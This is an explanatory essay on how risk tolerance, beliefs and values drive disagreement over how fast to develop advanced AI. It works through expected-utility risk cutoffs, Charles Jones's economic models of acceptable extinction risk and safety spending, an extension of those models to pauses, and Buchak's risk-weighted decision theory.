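# Risk tolerance and the disagreement over how fast to develop AI

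## How risk tolerance enters the dispute over AI speed

Risk tolerance is how much chance of a bad outcome a person will accept for a given benefit, holding fixed how likely they think each outcome is and how good or bad they think it would be. It matters for AI because many of the people building the most advanced systems expect great benefits from them but also see some chance of disaster. Two people can agree on that chance and still disagree about whether to keep building the systems.

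Slowing AI means deliberately reducing the pace of frontier AI development, which is work on the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A pause is a slowdown that stops this work for a time. In 2026 the idea divided laboratory heads, their employees, politicians and the public. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, listed Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk as supporters, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as opponents. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted training halted, while others thought the safety problems could be fixed, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. President Donald Trump resisted slowing because he feared China would gain an advantage, though 64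 percent of American adults said in a poll that AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

### Beliefs, values and risk tolerance

People can disagree about how fast to develop AI because they have different beliefs about probability, different values, or different risk tolerance, and often because of a mixture of these.

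Much of the public dispute is about how dangerous AI is. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives his organisation's view that superintelligent AI (AI far smarter than all humans) would go catastrophically wrong if people built it with current methods. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what everyone reads. Two people with the same ordinary tolerance for risk could disagree about whether to stop if one shared Scher's forecast and the other shared LeCun's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of the existential risk from AI of 99 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from LeCun.

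Field also surveyed 111 AI experts, asking when people should build artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On average, those who answered "soon" slightly agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly (3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5), while those who answered "never" disagreed (1.8). The pace experts want is therefore related to how controllable they think the technology is. But none of the nine statements the experts rated concerned how large a risk they would take, so the survey doesn't show how much experts who shared the same beliefs would still disagree.

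People's values determine what they count as a loss or a gain, and how large they consider it. People who hold an impersonal view in ethics count the loss of future people who would otherwise have lived, as well as the deaths of those alive today. They will rate human extinction a far greater loss than people who hold a person-affecting view, who count only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Political values matter too. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the US government to make human control of AI a high priority, yet 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans think development is too fast. The Los Angeles Times notes that Republicans in the same poll put more weight on economic growth and on competing with China. Voters who value an American lead will see more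 to lose in a delay. The poll does not establish that this explains the gap, since the parties may also differ in how dangerous they think AI is.

People with the same beliefs and values can still differ in risk tolerance. Two patients may believe the same odds of dying in an operation and be equally afraid of death and equally eager to recover, yet one agrees to the operation and the other declines.

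Arguments about AI seldom separate how likely the outcomes are, how good or bad they would be, and how much risk is acceptable. In a November 2026 essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei rejected a stop or a pause because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. The claim about safety is a belief about probability, and the claim about benefits concerns the size of the gain. The claim about authoritarian states combines a forecast of what rivals would do with a judgement of how bad that would be. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe development impossible, which implies a limit to the risk he would accept, though he did not quantify it.

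### The go-ahead rule

A person's catastrophe probability, which people in the field often call p(doom), is their estimate of the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. The estimate means little unless they specify the catastrophe and the time period, since a 5 percent chance of human extinction this century and a 5 percent chance of a very destructive cyberattack this decade are quite different claims. It also depends on how developers proceed. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *doom as a bad method not a utopia trade off* argued that nobody should talk about p(doom) without an assumption about the route to general AI, because a race at full speed is only one possibility. In the example below, the catastrophe is an existential catastrophe before 2100 (human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been), and the estimate assumes that developers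 go ahead at full speed.

A person's risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still go ahead with advanced AI.

Take three people.

| | Catastrophe probability | Risk cutoff | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 10% | Go ahead |
| Ben | 5% | 1% | Do not go ahead |
| Cara | 0.5% | 1% | Go ahead |

Ann and Ben share a belief about the risk but disagree on policy. Ann and Cara agree on policy, Ann because she will accept a fairly large risk and Cara because she thinks the risk is small. If new research persuaded everyone that the true figure was 3 percent, that agreement would end, because Cara would side with Ben and Ann would not change her position. Such research can settle the disagreement between Ben and Cara, who differ only in their estimates. It can settle the one between Ann and Ben only if it persuades them both that the risk is below 1 percent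 or above 10 percent. If they both put the risk between those figures, they can agree on all the facts about the danger and still disagree about policy.

A cutoff can look like an arbitrary number, but one can derive it from expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Set the value of carrying on without advanced AI at zero. Let G be the gain if advanced AI goes well, L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and p the catastrophe probability. The expected utility of going ahead is then

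(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is greater than zero, and going ahead beats abstaining, whenever

p < G / (G + L)

The fraction on the right is the risk cutoff. Ann's 10 percent means she rates the catastrophe as 9 times as bad as success is good, since 1 / (1 + 9) is one tenth. Ben's and Cara's 1 percent means a ratio of 99 to 1. If the gain from success is set at 1, going ahead is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 to Ann and 0.95 − 4.95 = −4 to Ben. It is worth 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5 to Cara, the same as to Ann, although Cara's risk estimate and cutoff are both lower than Ann's.

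### From whether to build to when

For almost everyone in the 2026 dispute, the choice was how fast to develop advanced AI, not whether to develop it at all. Huamani reports that Altman expected progress to stay rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be, and that he judged the added safety well worth the slower pace. Evaluating that position requires a different calculation from comparing advanced AI now with no advanced AI ever.

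Suppose developers can go now, with catastrophe probability p₀, or wait a year and then go, with a lower probability p₁. Waiting has a cost c. The cost includes the benefits that arrive a year late and the people who die in the meantime whom AI might have saved, a consideration at the centre of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of the timing choice. It may also include ground lost to rivals: when Anthropic put off training a new model by at least six weeks, Amodei called that a very substantial delay for companies rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A delay is worthwhile if the risk it removes outweighs what it costs:

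(p₀ − p₁) × (G + L) > c

The risk removed counts in proportion to G + L because avoiding a catastrophe both averts the loss and secures the gain. Since the cutoff is G / (G + L), the same condition also reads

p₀ − p₁ > cutoff × (c / G)

To justify a delay, the reduction in risk must exceed the person's cutoff multiplied by the share of the gain that the delay uses up. If waiting a year uses up 2 percent of the gain, Ann would need the wait to reduce the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points, while Ben and Cara would need a reduction of more than 0.02 percentage points.

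Now suppose a year of extra safety work would remove a fifth of the danger. Ann's estimate falls from 5 percent to 4, and Cara's from 0.5 to 0.4. Both reductions are several times what they need to justify the delay, so both prefer to wait, even though each would go ahead if the choice were now or never. Ben agrees that later is better than now, but he would rather not build at all until the risk had fallen below 1 percent. If the year would remove only a fiftieth of the danger, Ann's estimate falls by 0.1 of a percentage point and Cara's by 0.01, which is too little for either of them to wait. Ben's estimate also falls by 0.1, and he still prefers to wait.

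A person can therefore hold a high cutoff, estimate the risk to be well below it, and ask for a slowdown without contradiction. The pace they favour also depends on how much safety they think a delay would add, which the yes-or-no rule leaves out. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent but thinks waiting a year would change nothing has no reason to wait, while someone who puts it at 2 percent and thinks the year would halve it has a strong reason. Knowing a person's p(doom) and cutoff is thus not enough to tell what pace they favour.

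The cost of waiting also depends on values. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant called building AI now instead of later a very bad trade in expected value. Another objected that most people care mainly about themselves and those close to them, and that a driver who would die on the way at normal speed is not wrong to risk driving at 200 miles an hour. They disagree about whose lives to count in c and L, and two people with the same attitude to gambling could still disagree about that.

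### What a stated cutoff contains

It is tempting to read a low cutoff as a sign of a cautious person and a high one as a sign of a reckless person. The formula shows why that inference fails. So far G and L have been finished utilities, with any attitude to risk already inside them. To see that attitude separately, measure the outcomes in some plain unit, such as years of good life, and let w be the extra weight a person puts on the loss because they dislike the gamble. Then

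cutoff = G / (G + w × L)

A person with w equal to 1 accepts any gamble that is favourable on average in those units, while a person with a larger w requires better odds. The multiplier is a simplification because it uses one number for two kinds of risk aversion that economists and philosophers distinguish. One comes from diminishing returns, where each further gain adds less than the one before, and the other comes from giving extra weight to bad outcomes as such.

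Ben's 1 percent could come from any of three different Bens, here set beside Ann with her gain as the unit.

| | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Extra weight (w) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Ben, counting future generations | 1 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Ben, expecting little from AI | 1/11 | 9 | 1 | 1% |
| Ben, wary of gambles | 1 | 9 | 11 | 1% |

Only the Ben in the last row has a lower risk tolerance than Ann. The other two Bens would take the same gambles as Ann if they saw the stakes as she does. Equal cutoffs don't imply equal risk tolerance either. If the wary Ben saw a gain of 11 instead of 1, his cutoff would rise to Ann's 10 percent, although he would be as wary as before.

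Economic modelling shows the same effect. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, found that the existential risk people would accept rose from 4 percent to 25 percent or more once he assumed that AI would also cut mortality in half, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*. In the formula, a 4 percent limit means that catastrophe is 24 times as bad as success is good, while a 25 percent limit means it is only 3 times as bad. The limit rises because the people in the model expect a larger benefit, not because they have become more tolerant of risk.

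People can favour a low threshold for pausing AI without being unusually averse to risk. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, writes in *Cutting AI Safety down to size* (2024) that the threshold for trying to get AI paused should be low, and that a 5 percent chance of extinction or catastrophe seems more than enough. A 5 percent cutoff requires only that the catastrophe be 19 times as bad as success is good. Plenty of people with no special dislike of gambling would accept that ratio for the death of everyone, and anyone who counts future generations would probably put it much higher. Elmore's threshold is also for a pause, which people can later lift. She might favour one at 5 percent because she thinks it would remove most of the risk, whatever her risk tolerance.

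The three Bens differ in what would change their minds. Good evidence that AI will cure the major diseases could persuade the Ben who expects little from AI to raise his cutoff to Ann's. A convincing argument that only present people count could do the same for the Ben who worries about future generations. Neither would change the wary Ben's mind, because he already agrees with Ann on both points.

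## Risk aversion as diminishing returns to wealth

Economists usually explain risk aversion by diminishing returns to consumption, meaning that the more goods and services people already use, the less they benefit from more. Someone who lives on $40,000 a year would be unwise to accept an even chance of gaining or losing $20,000, because the money they could lose pays for food and rent, while the money they could win would buy things they need less. They can refuse the bet without disliking risk itself. On this account, how much extinction risk people should accept from AI depends on how much better their lives would be if AI made them many times richer.

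### The curvature parameter

The formula economists most often use for diminishing returns has one main parameter, γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, the value to them of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. The utility of consuming an amount c is

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), if γ has any other value

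The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, which has a utility of zero.

With γ = 1, or logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. With γ above 1, utility has a ceiling of ū. At γ = 2, for example, utility is ū − 1/c, which approaches ū as consumption c grows.

The ceiling rules out some gambles altogether. Suppose a coin toss will either halve a person's consumption or multiply it. Someone with logarithmic utility accepts if the prize is better than a doubling, but someone with γ = 2 refuses whatever the prize. If c is 1 today, halving it lowers their utility by 1 unit, and even infinite consumption would raise it by only 1.

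### How long to run a dangerous AI

Charles Jones's estimates of acceptable risk are based on this formula. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones imagines a planner who adds up everyone's utility and decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The only loss the planner counts from extinction is the utility people would otherwise have had.

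To weigh greater wealth against the risk of death, the planner needs to know how much better an ordinary life is than death. Jones takes this from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. A typical American figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. This sets ū to 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

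The planner should keep the AI running until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Here that ratio is 10. As people get richer, they value each year of life more and the next increase in consumption less, at a rate that depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year rises from 6 to 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at an accumulated risk of 2 percent.

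If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio is 5. That is already below 6, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever the value of γ. At 1 percent, the logarithmic planner runs it for 40 years. Jones stresses that he made up both risk figures for illustration.

### The cutoff for a single decision

Jones's second model fits the go-ahead rule of the previous section more closely. The planner decides once whether to adopt AI. Adoption raises growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent for good, but with some probability it kills everyone at the outset. The highest probability the planner will accept is

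cutoff = 1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI)

This is the earlier formula, G / (G + L), in another form. L is the value of the future without AI, because extinction forfeits all of it, and G is what AI adds to that value if it goes well.

When γ = 2, utility each year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, net of births, and people die at a rate of 1 percent a year, so the weight on future utility falls by 2 percent a year.

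- A life at the ceiling would be worth 7 / 0.02 = 350.
- Without AI, people fall short of the ceiling by 1/c, a gap that closes at 2 percent a year. The gap costs 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325.
- With AI, the gap closes at 10 percent a year and costs 1 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which leaves 341.7.

The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. In the terms used earlier, catastrophe is 19.5 times as bad as success is good.

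Jones reports these cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The first row approximates logarithmic utility. With γ at exactly 1, the same method gives 36.4 percent for 10 percent growth, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption.

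### Why longer lives count for more than riches

The worked example also shows why faster growth eventually makes little difference once γ exceeds 1. Growth can only close the gap between people's present lives and the ceiling. At γ = 2 that gap is worth 25 out of 350, so no growth rate can raise the cutoff above 25/350, or 7.1 percent. The cutoff is 6.3 percent with growth of 30 percent a year and 6.9 percent with growth of 100 percent a year. At γ = 3 the limit is 2.6 percent.

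Longer lives raise the value of a life at the ceiling above 350. If AI halves mortality to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, a life at the ceiling is worth 7 / 0.015 = 467, and the cutoff for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent. Jones (2025), in slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, explains that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people could use more years to enjoy the living standards they have. Dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same loss to each individual, so a fall in one risk can offset a rise in the other.

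The growth figures also assume that the gains begin immediately. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains must wait until AI can do nearly all the tasks that production depends on, because the few left to humans hold back the rest. The dangers may come sooner, since a criminal needs to break only one weak link, such as the computer system of a virology lab. If the catastrophe risk comes first and growth takes 20 years to speed up, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 4.9 percent to 2.3 percent.

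### Does gamma measure risk tolerance?

Economists call γ the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Jones suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs, who may not be very risk-averse, might take a one-in-three risk as the logarithmic planner would. He told SIEPR that the people designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person and so be more willing to take such gambles.

But γ changes how good or bad a person thinks the outcomes are, which risk tolerance, as defined here, holds fixed. A planner with γ = 1 and a planner with γ = 3 both maximise expected utility and give no extra weight to bad outcomes. They disagree about how much good it does to be very rich. A general reluctance to gamble would lower the cutoff whatever people stood to win. The table below uses Jones's assumptions but separates the two prizes to check whether a high γ does the same.

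| γ | Cutoff for 10% growth alone | Cutoff for halved mortality alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4% | 28.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% |

Raising γ from 1 to 3 cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of 19 when the benefit is greater wealth, but hardly changes it when the benefit is longer life. Jones's parameter therefore measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value to someone. An entrepreneur who accepts a 36 percent risk in this model does so because they still value extra wealth highly. In terms of the earlier example, they are closer to someone who expects much from AI than to someone relaxed about danger.

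For gambles over money, satiation and risk aversion are the same thing if diminishing returns fully explain people's choices about risk, such as how they invest and insure. Researchers estimate γ partly from those choices, but that gives no reason to expect the same γ to apply to a gamble with everyone's life. Even for money, satiation and risk aversion differ if people also give extra weight to bad outcomes as such, a possibility that expected utility excludes.

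### Which gamma, and is there a ceiling?

Much depends on whether γ exceeds 1, but the evidence conflicts. Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, notes that estimates from financial markets put γ above 1, often well above. He also notes that the value people place on their lives should then rise by at least γ percent for each 1 percent rise in income. In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, a 1 percent rise in consumption should raise the dollar value of a year of life by about 2.2 percent. Estimates from labour and product markets put the increase at only 0.5 to 0.6 percent.

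Taken at face value, those estimates would require a γ of about 0.4 in Jones's model. Utility would then have no ceiling, permanent 10 percent growth would be infinitely valuable, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls the corresponding result for infinite consumption unappealing, and notes that most economists working on such questions assume a γ above 1. He is partly choosing the assumption for its conclusion, which is defensible if he is more confident that nobody should take a 99 percent risk of extinction to get rich than he is in any estimate of γ. The estimates also come from people at ordinary incomes, so they are weak evidence about the value of being a thousand times richer.

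A γ slightly above 1 weakens the result but does not remove it. The blogger harsimony puts measured values at around 1.5, which in Jones's model gives a cutoff of 10.3 percent for 10 percent growth and a limit of 16.7 percent however fast growth is. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build a separate model of futures in which AI takes over, and their result also depends on the ceiling. Unless utility is unbounded, their planner would pay heavily to reduce extinction risk and might decline to develop the technology if some risk remained.

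AI may also raise the ceiling, ū, by inventing new kinds of goods. The economist Philip Trammell has argued that unlimited wealth can buy a better life today than it could a thousand years ago, because people have since invented new medicines, foods and devices. If ū rose at once from 7 to 8 at γ = 2, the cutoff for 10 percent growth would rise from 4.9 percent to 17 percent. But human inventors would also raise the ceiling in time, so only the part of the increase that AI brings forward should count in its favour.

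The model is less reliable for poor people. Jones observes that those with little consumption should accept more risk, since each gain is worth more to them, and he told SIEPR that poorer countries may be more willing than the United States to gamble on AI. That is plausible, but with γ = 2 and a ceiling of 7, utility falls below zero for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year. Read literally, the formula implies that such people would be better off dead, and with γ = 3 the threshold rises to about $11,000. Billions of people live on less and plainly value their lives. One could set a separate ū for them based on what they pay to avoid danger, but Jones's figures describe the average American and do not apply worldwide.

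### What a pause is worth in the model

In Jones's first model the economy grows only while the AI runs, and in the second the planner must adopt the AI now or never. Tom Houlden relaxed both restrictions in a post for the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. He began by letting the economy grow at 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. The near-logarithmic planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. In some cases, Houlden's planner never runs the AI even though Jones's would run it for a while. This happens when γ = 2 because, using the figures above, a year of growth at 10 percent instead of 2 is worth about 2 units, while a 1 percent chance of losing a future worth 325 is an expected loss of 3.25.

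Houlden then considered a more powerful AI, which delivers 30 percent growth at an annual risk of 1 percent, and supposed that a six-month pause would reduce that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In his calculations, the pause raised the value of the future by up to 3.27 percent when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction. Otherwise, the pause lowered the value by at most about 0.4 percent, because it delayed the growth.

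When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, the best choices included pauses of 5 and 13 years, but only where γ was low or the planner discounted the future little. He corrected this part in August 2025 because his code had stopped at choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With new code, pausing was the best choice in more cases.

A recalculation for γ = 2 supports the correction. With a discount rate of 2 percent and a danger that shrinks by 10 percent for each year of pause, running the AI at once gives an expected value of 328.9, and running it after ten years gives 331.8. Even a six-month pause gives a small gain, to 329.1, so the losses Houlden reports from a six-month pause at higher γ also call for caution. Diminishing returns make AI's riches less valuable to people with a high γ, which lowers their cutoff and also reduces what they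 lose by waiting.

Houlden assumes that the pause reduces the danger, but he says that stopping alone is unlikely to make AI safer and that a pause would need to come with investment in safety work.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A society can also buy safety while development continues. Jones's 2025 paper takes it as given that people will build advanced AI and asks how much income they should give up to make it less dangerous. At the best level of spending, where s is the share of income spent,

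s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones puts it at 0.01 or more, assumes a risk of 1 percent, and values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

Optimal spending is much higher in the full model. In the baseline, γ is 2, the risk is 1 percent over the next ten years, spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during Covid-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

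At γ = 2, Jones's planner will accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Yet even at a risk of 1 percent, a person with the same preferences would still give up nearly a sixth of their income for ten years to remove a third of that risk. Jones's slides list slowing down and investing in safety research among the possible ways to reduce the risk.

The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody knows how much it would reduce the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs, but it was zero in a third of them, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Those shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't evidence of how likely each case is. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said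 he could not say what the right number was, only that it was far above current spending.

These figures exclude people not yet born. When Jones adds future people equal in number to those now alive, the baseline rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should rely on the calculation that excludes future people. They write that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, while the argument from future generations would demand extreme sacrifices that a democratic government cannot ask of people alive today.

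### If future generations count

A purely selfish person who discounts their own future by 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent annual chance of dying would arrive at the same cutoffs as Jones's 2023 tables, 325 and 341.7. On an impersonal view, extinction destroys a much longer future, and the planner should discount it less.

If AI brings only wealth, a lower discount lowers the cutoff. When the total discount falls from 2 percent a year to 0.1 percent, the highest risk that even infinite consumption can justify at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 percent to 0.7 percent. Ordinary growth would make later generations rich anyway, so AI puts the whole future at risk only to make people rich sooner. Jones shows that the cutoff falls to zero as the discount does.

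If AI also lengthens lives, Jones finds the reverse. With a low discount rate, infinite consumption and halved mortality, the cutoff at γ = 2 rises to 91 percent. This result depends on what happens to births. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever, and the planner accepts the risk for a chance at vast numbers of extra people. He recognises the problem and offers a second example with a fixed number of births each year, in which doubling the length of life doubles the population and the cutoff is 50 percent. But long-lived people might have fewer children, or the planet might support only a limited number of people. If the population stayed the same size, longer lives would not add to the total years lived, and a planner who counts only that total would again accept almost no risk.

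harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objects from the other side that an AI able to double lifespans could surely raise births as well. Allowing for this, with population growth rising from 1 percent a year to 2, lifts the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 52. The post also identifies a flaw in the result: the acceptable risk keeps rising with population growth until it reaches certain extinction. Repeated gambles would be ruinous well before that. A society that took a 30 percent risk five times would have a 17 percent chance of surviving.

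As a remedy, harsimony proposes applying diminishing returns to the number of people too. Logarithmic returns to population lower the acceptable risk to 36 percent, but the calculation behind that figure is questionable. It sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, and also gives extinction a value of zero, so the people now alive add nothing to the loss from extinction. A version with more strongly diminishing returns, which starts from the actual population, gives 8 percent however fast the population grows. That is close to the 7.1 percent that infinite wealth alone could justify in Jones's table, because this version caps the value of additional people, so population growth adds almost nothing to the case for taking the risk.

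## Giving extra weight to the worst outcome

Diminishing returns can't explain all the caution people show towards gambles. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however much money they had. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if diminishing returns were their only reason, they would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, yet hardly anyone would refuse if the possible gain were a billion dollars.

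In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak uses Rabin's result to argue that people have two separate reasons for preferring a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100. Someone who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket has little use for a second $50. Someone else may value the second $50 as much as the first but still not want to risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to attribute both choices to diminishing returns, even though only the second person's choice reflects their risk tolerance.

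### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting that improvement. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one,

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The function r rises from 0 when p is 0 to 1 when p is 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a coin toss for $100 is worth only $25 to someone who values every dollar equally. Raising the chance of a prize from 90 to 100 percent is then worth more than raising it from 50 to 60 percent, because it adds 0.19 to the prize's weight instead of 0.11. Buchak offers this as a theory of what is rational, not as a description of how people behave, as Briggs (2015) explains in a review of *Risk and Rationality*.

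Suppose catastrophe is worth 0, carrying on without advanced AI is worth 10, and success is worth 11, and that going ahead has a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The expected utility of going ahead is 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, which is higher than the 10 from stopping. If r(p) = p², the value of going ahead is 0.95² × 11 ≈ 9.93, so stopping is better.

Under expected utility, the risk cutoff is 1/11, or 9.1 percent. With the squared function, the square of the chance of success must exceed 10/11. The chance of success must therefore be above 95.3 percent, so the risk cutoff is 4.7 percent.

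Extra weight on the worst outcome also makes delay more attractive. Suppose the risk is now 4 percent, which is acceptable under both rules, and delaying a year for safety work would lower it to 3 percent. Under expected utility, the delay is worthwhile if it sacrifices less than 11 percent of the gain from AI. With the squared function, the limit is 23 percent.

The next table varies the risk function and keeps the same values for the three outcomes.

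| Risk function | Sure sum equal to a coin toss for $100 | Risk cutoff for AI |
|---|---|---|
| p (expected utility) | $50 | 9.1% |
| p^1.5 | $35 | 6.2% |
| p² | $25 | 4.7% |
| p^2.6 | $17 | 3.6% |
| Maximin | $0 | 0% |

The fourth row is close to the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024), Buchak's limit is roughly a person who cares five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. That person's cutoff is about two fifths of the cutoff under expected utility.

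That is a modest reduction compared with the differences between people's stated cutoffs. In the earlier example, the Ben who was wary of gambles had the same values as Ann, but his cutoff was 1 percent and hers was 10 percent. If his risk function were a power of p, the exponent would have to be about 10.5, and he would then sell a 50 percent chance of $100 for 7 cents. He could be less peculiar if his risk function were steep only near certainty, so that he was calm about coin tosses but hated any small chance of disaster. Unless people's risk functions have that shape, a tenfold difference in cutoffs probably comes largely from different views of the stakes.

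Maximin, in the last row, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Buchak's formula, it sets r to zero for every probability below 1. Someone who follows it would reject AI over a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe. But humanity could also go extinct without advanced AI, through nuclear war or a pandemic. If extinction is the worst outcome of both options, maximin gives no reason to prefer either. It has more support as a rule for people who have no probabilities to work with.

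### The independence axiom

The main objection to risk-weighted rules is that they violate the independence axiom, one of the conditions from which theorists derive expected utility. Under this axiom, the choice between two options should not depend on circumstances in which both lead to the same result.

The economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people violate it. Mogensen presents them as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

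| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $5M | $0 |
| B | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| C | $0 | $5M | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1M | $1M |

People tend to prefer B to A, because B guarantees a million dollars, and C to D, because both will probably pay nothing and C has the larger prize. A and B differ only on the last eleven tickets, where A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. By the independence axiom, anyone who prefers B to A should therefore prefer D to C. Buchak's theory allows people to prefer both B to A and C to D. If $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, the squared function gives B a value of 1 and A 0.99, while C gets 0.02 and D 0.012.

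People who violate the axiom can make plans that they will not carry out. Suppose a developer who uses the squared function faces the AI gamble above, but there is an even chance that a rival will first produce safe advanced AI, which gives the value 11 whatever the developer does. The developer must decide in advance what to do if the rival fails. A plan to go ahead has an overall catastrophe risk of 2.5 percent and a value of 0.975² × 11 = 10.46. A plan to abstain leads to 11 or 10 with equal chances, which is worth 10 + 0.5² × 1 = 10.25. The developer therefore plans to go ahead. But if the rival does fail, the developer faces the original gamble, worth 9.93 against 10 for abstaining, and abandons the plan, even though the developer had foreseen this case. An expected utility maximiser would plan to go ahead and then do so.

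Buchak replies that the axiom presupposes an answer to a question that beliefs and desires leave open, which is how much weight to give to securing a tolerable minimum and how much to pursuing the best result. She thinks rationality permits more than one answer. In her formal theory, the disputed condition is Unrestricted Tradeoff Consistency, which implies that an improvement counts equally whichever outcome of a gamble it improves. She compares weighing outcomes to distributing money between people. One might think it fair to take $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not the reverse. Similarly, one might accept a $20 cut in the best outcome for a $10 rise in the worst. She keeps a weaker condition, which applies only when the possible states fall in the same order, from worst to best, in each gamble.

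She also denies that such people are pessimists. Her axioms require that a person's probabilities not depend on how good or bad the outcomes are, so giving extinction extra weight does not mean thinking it more likely.

Her reply makes the Allais choices understandable, but it does not help the developer keep to the plan. This is a small problem for a decision made once, but a more serious one for AI companies, which decide again with each model whether to continue. Defenders of expected utility sometimes explain the Allais choices by counting regret as part of the outcome, since winning nothing is worse after turning down a sure million. That explanation does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to feel regret.

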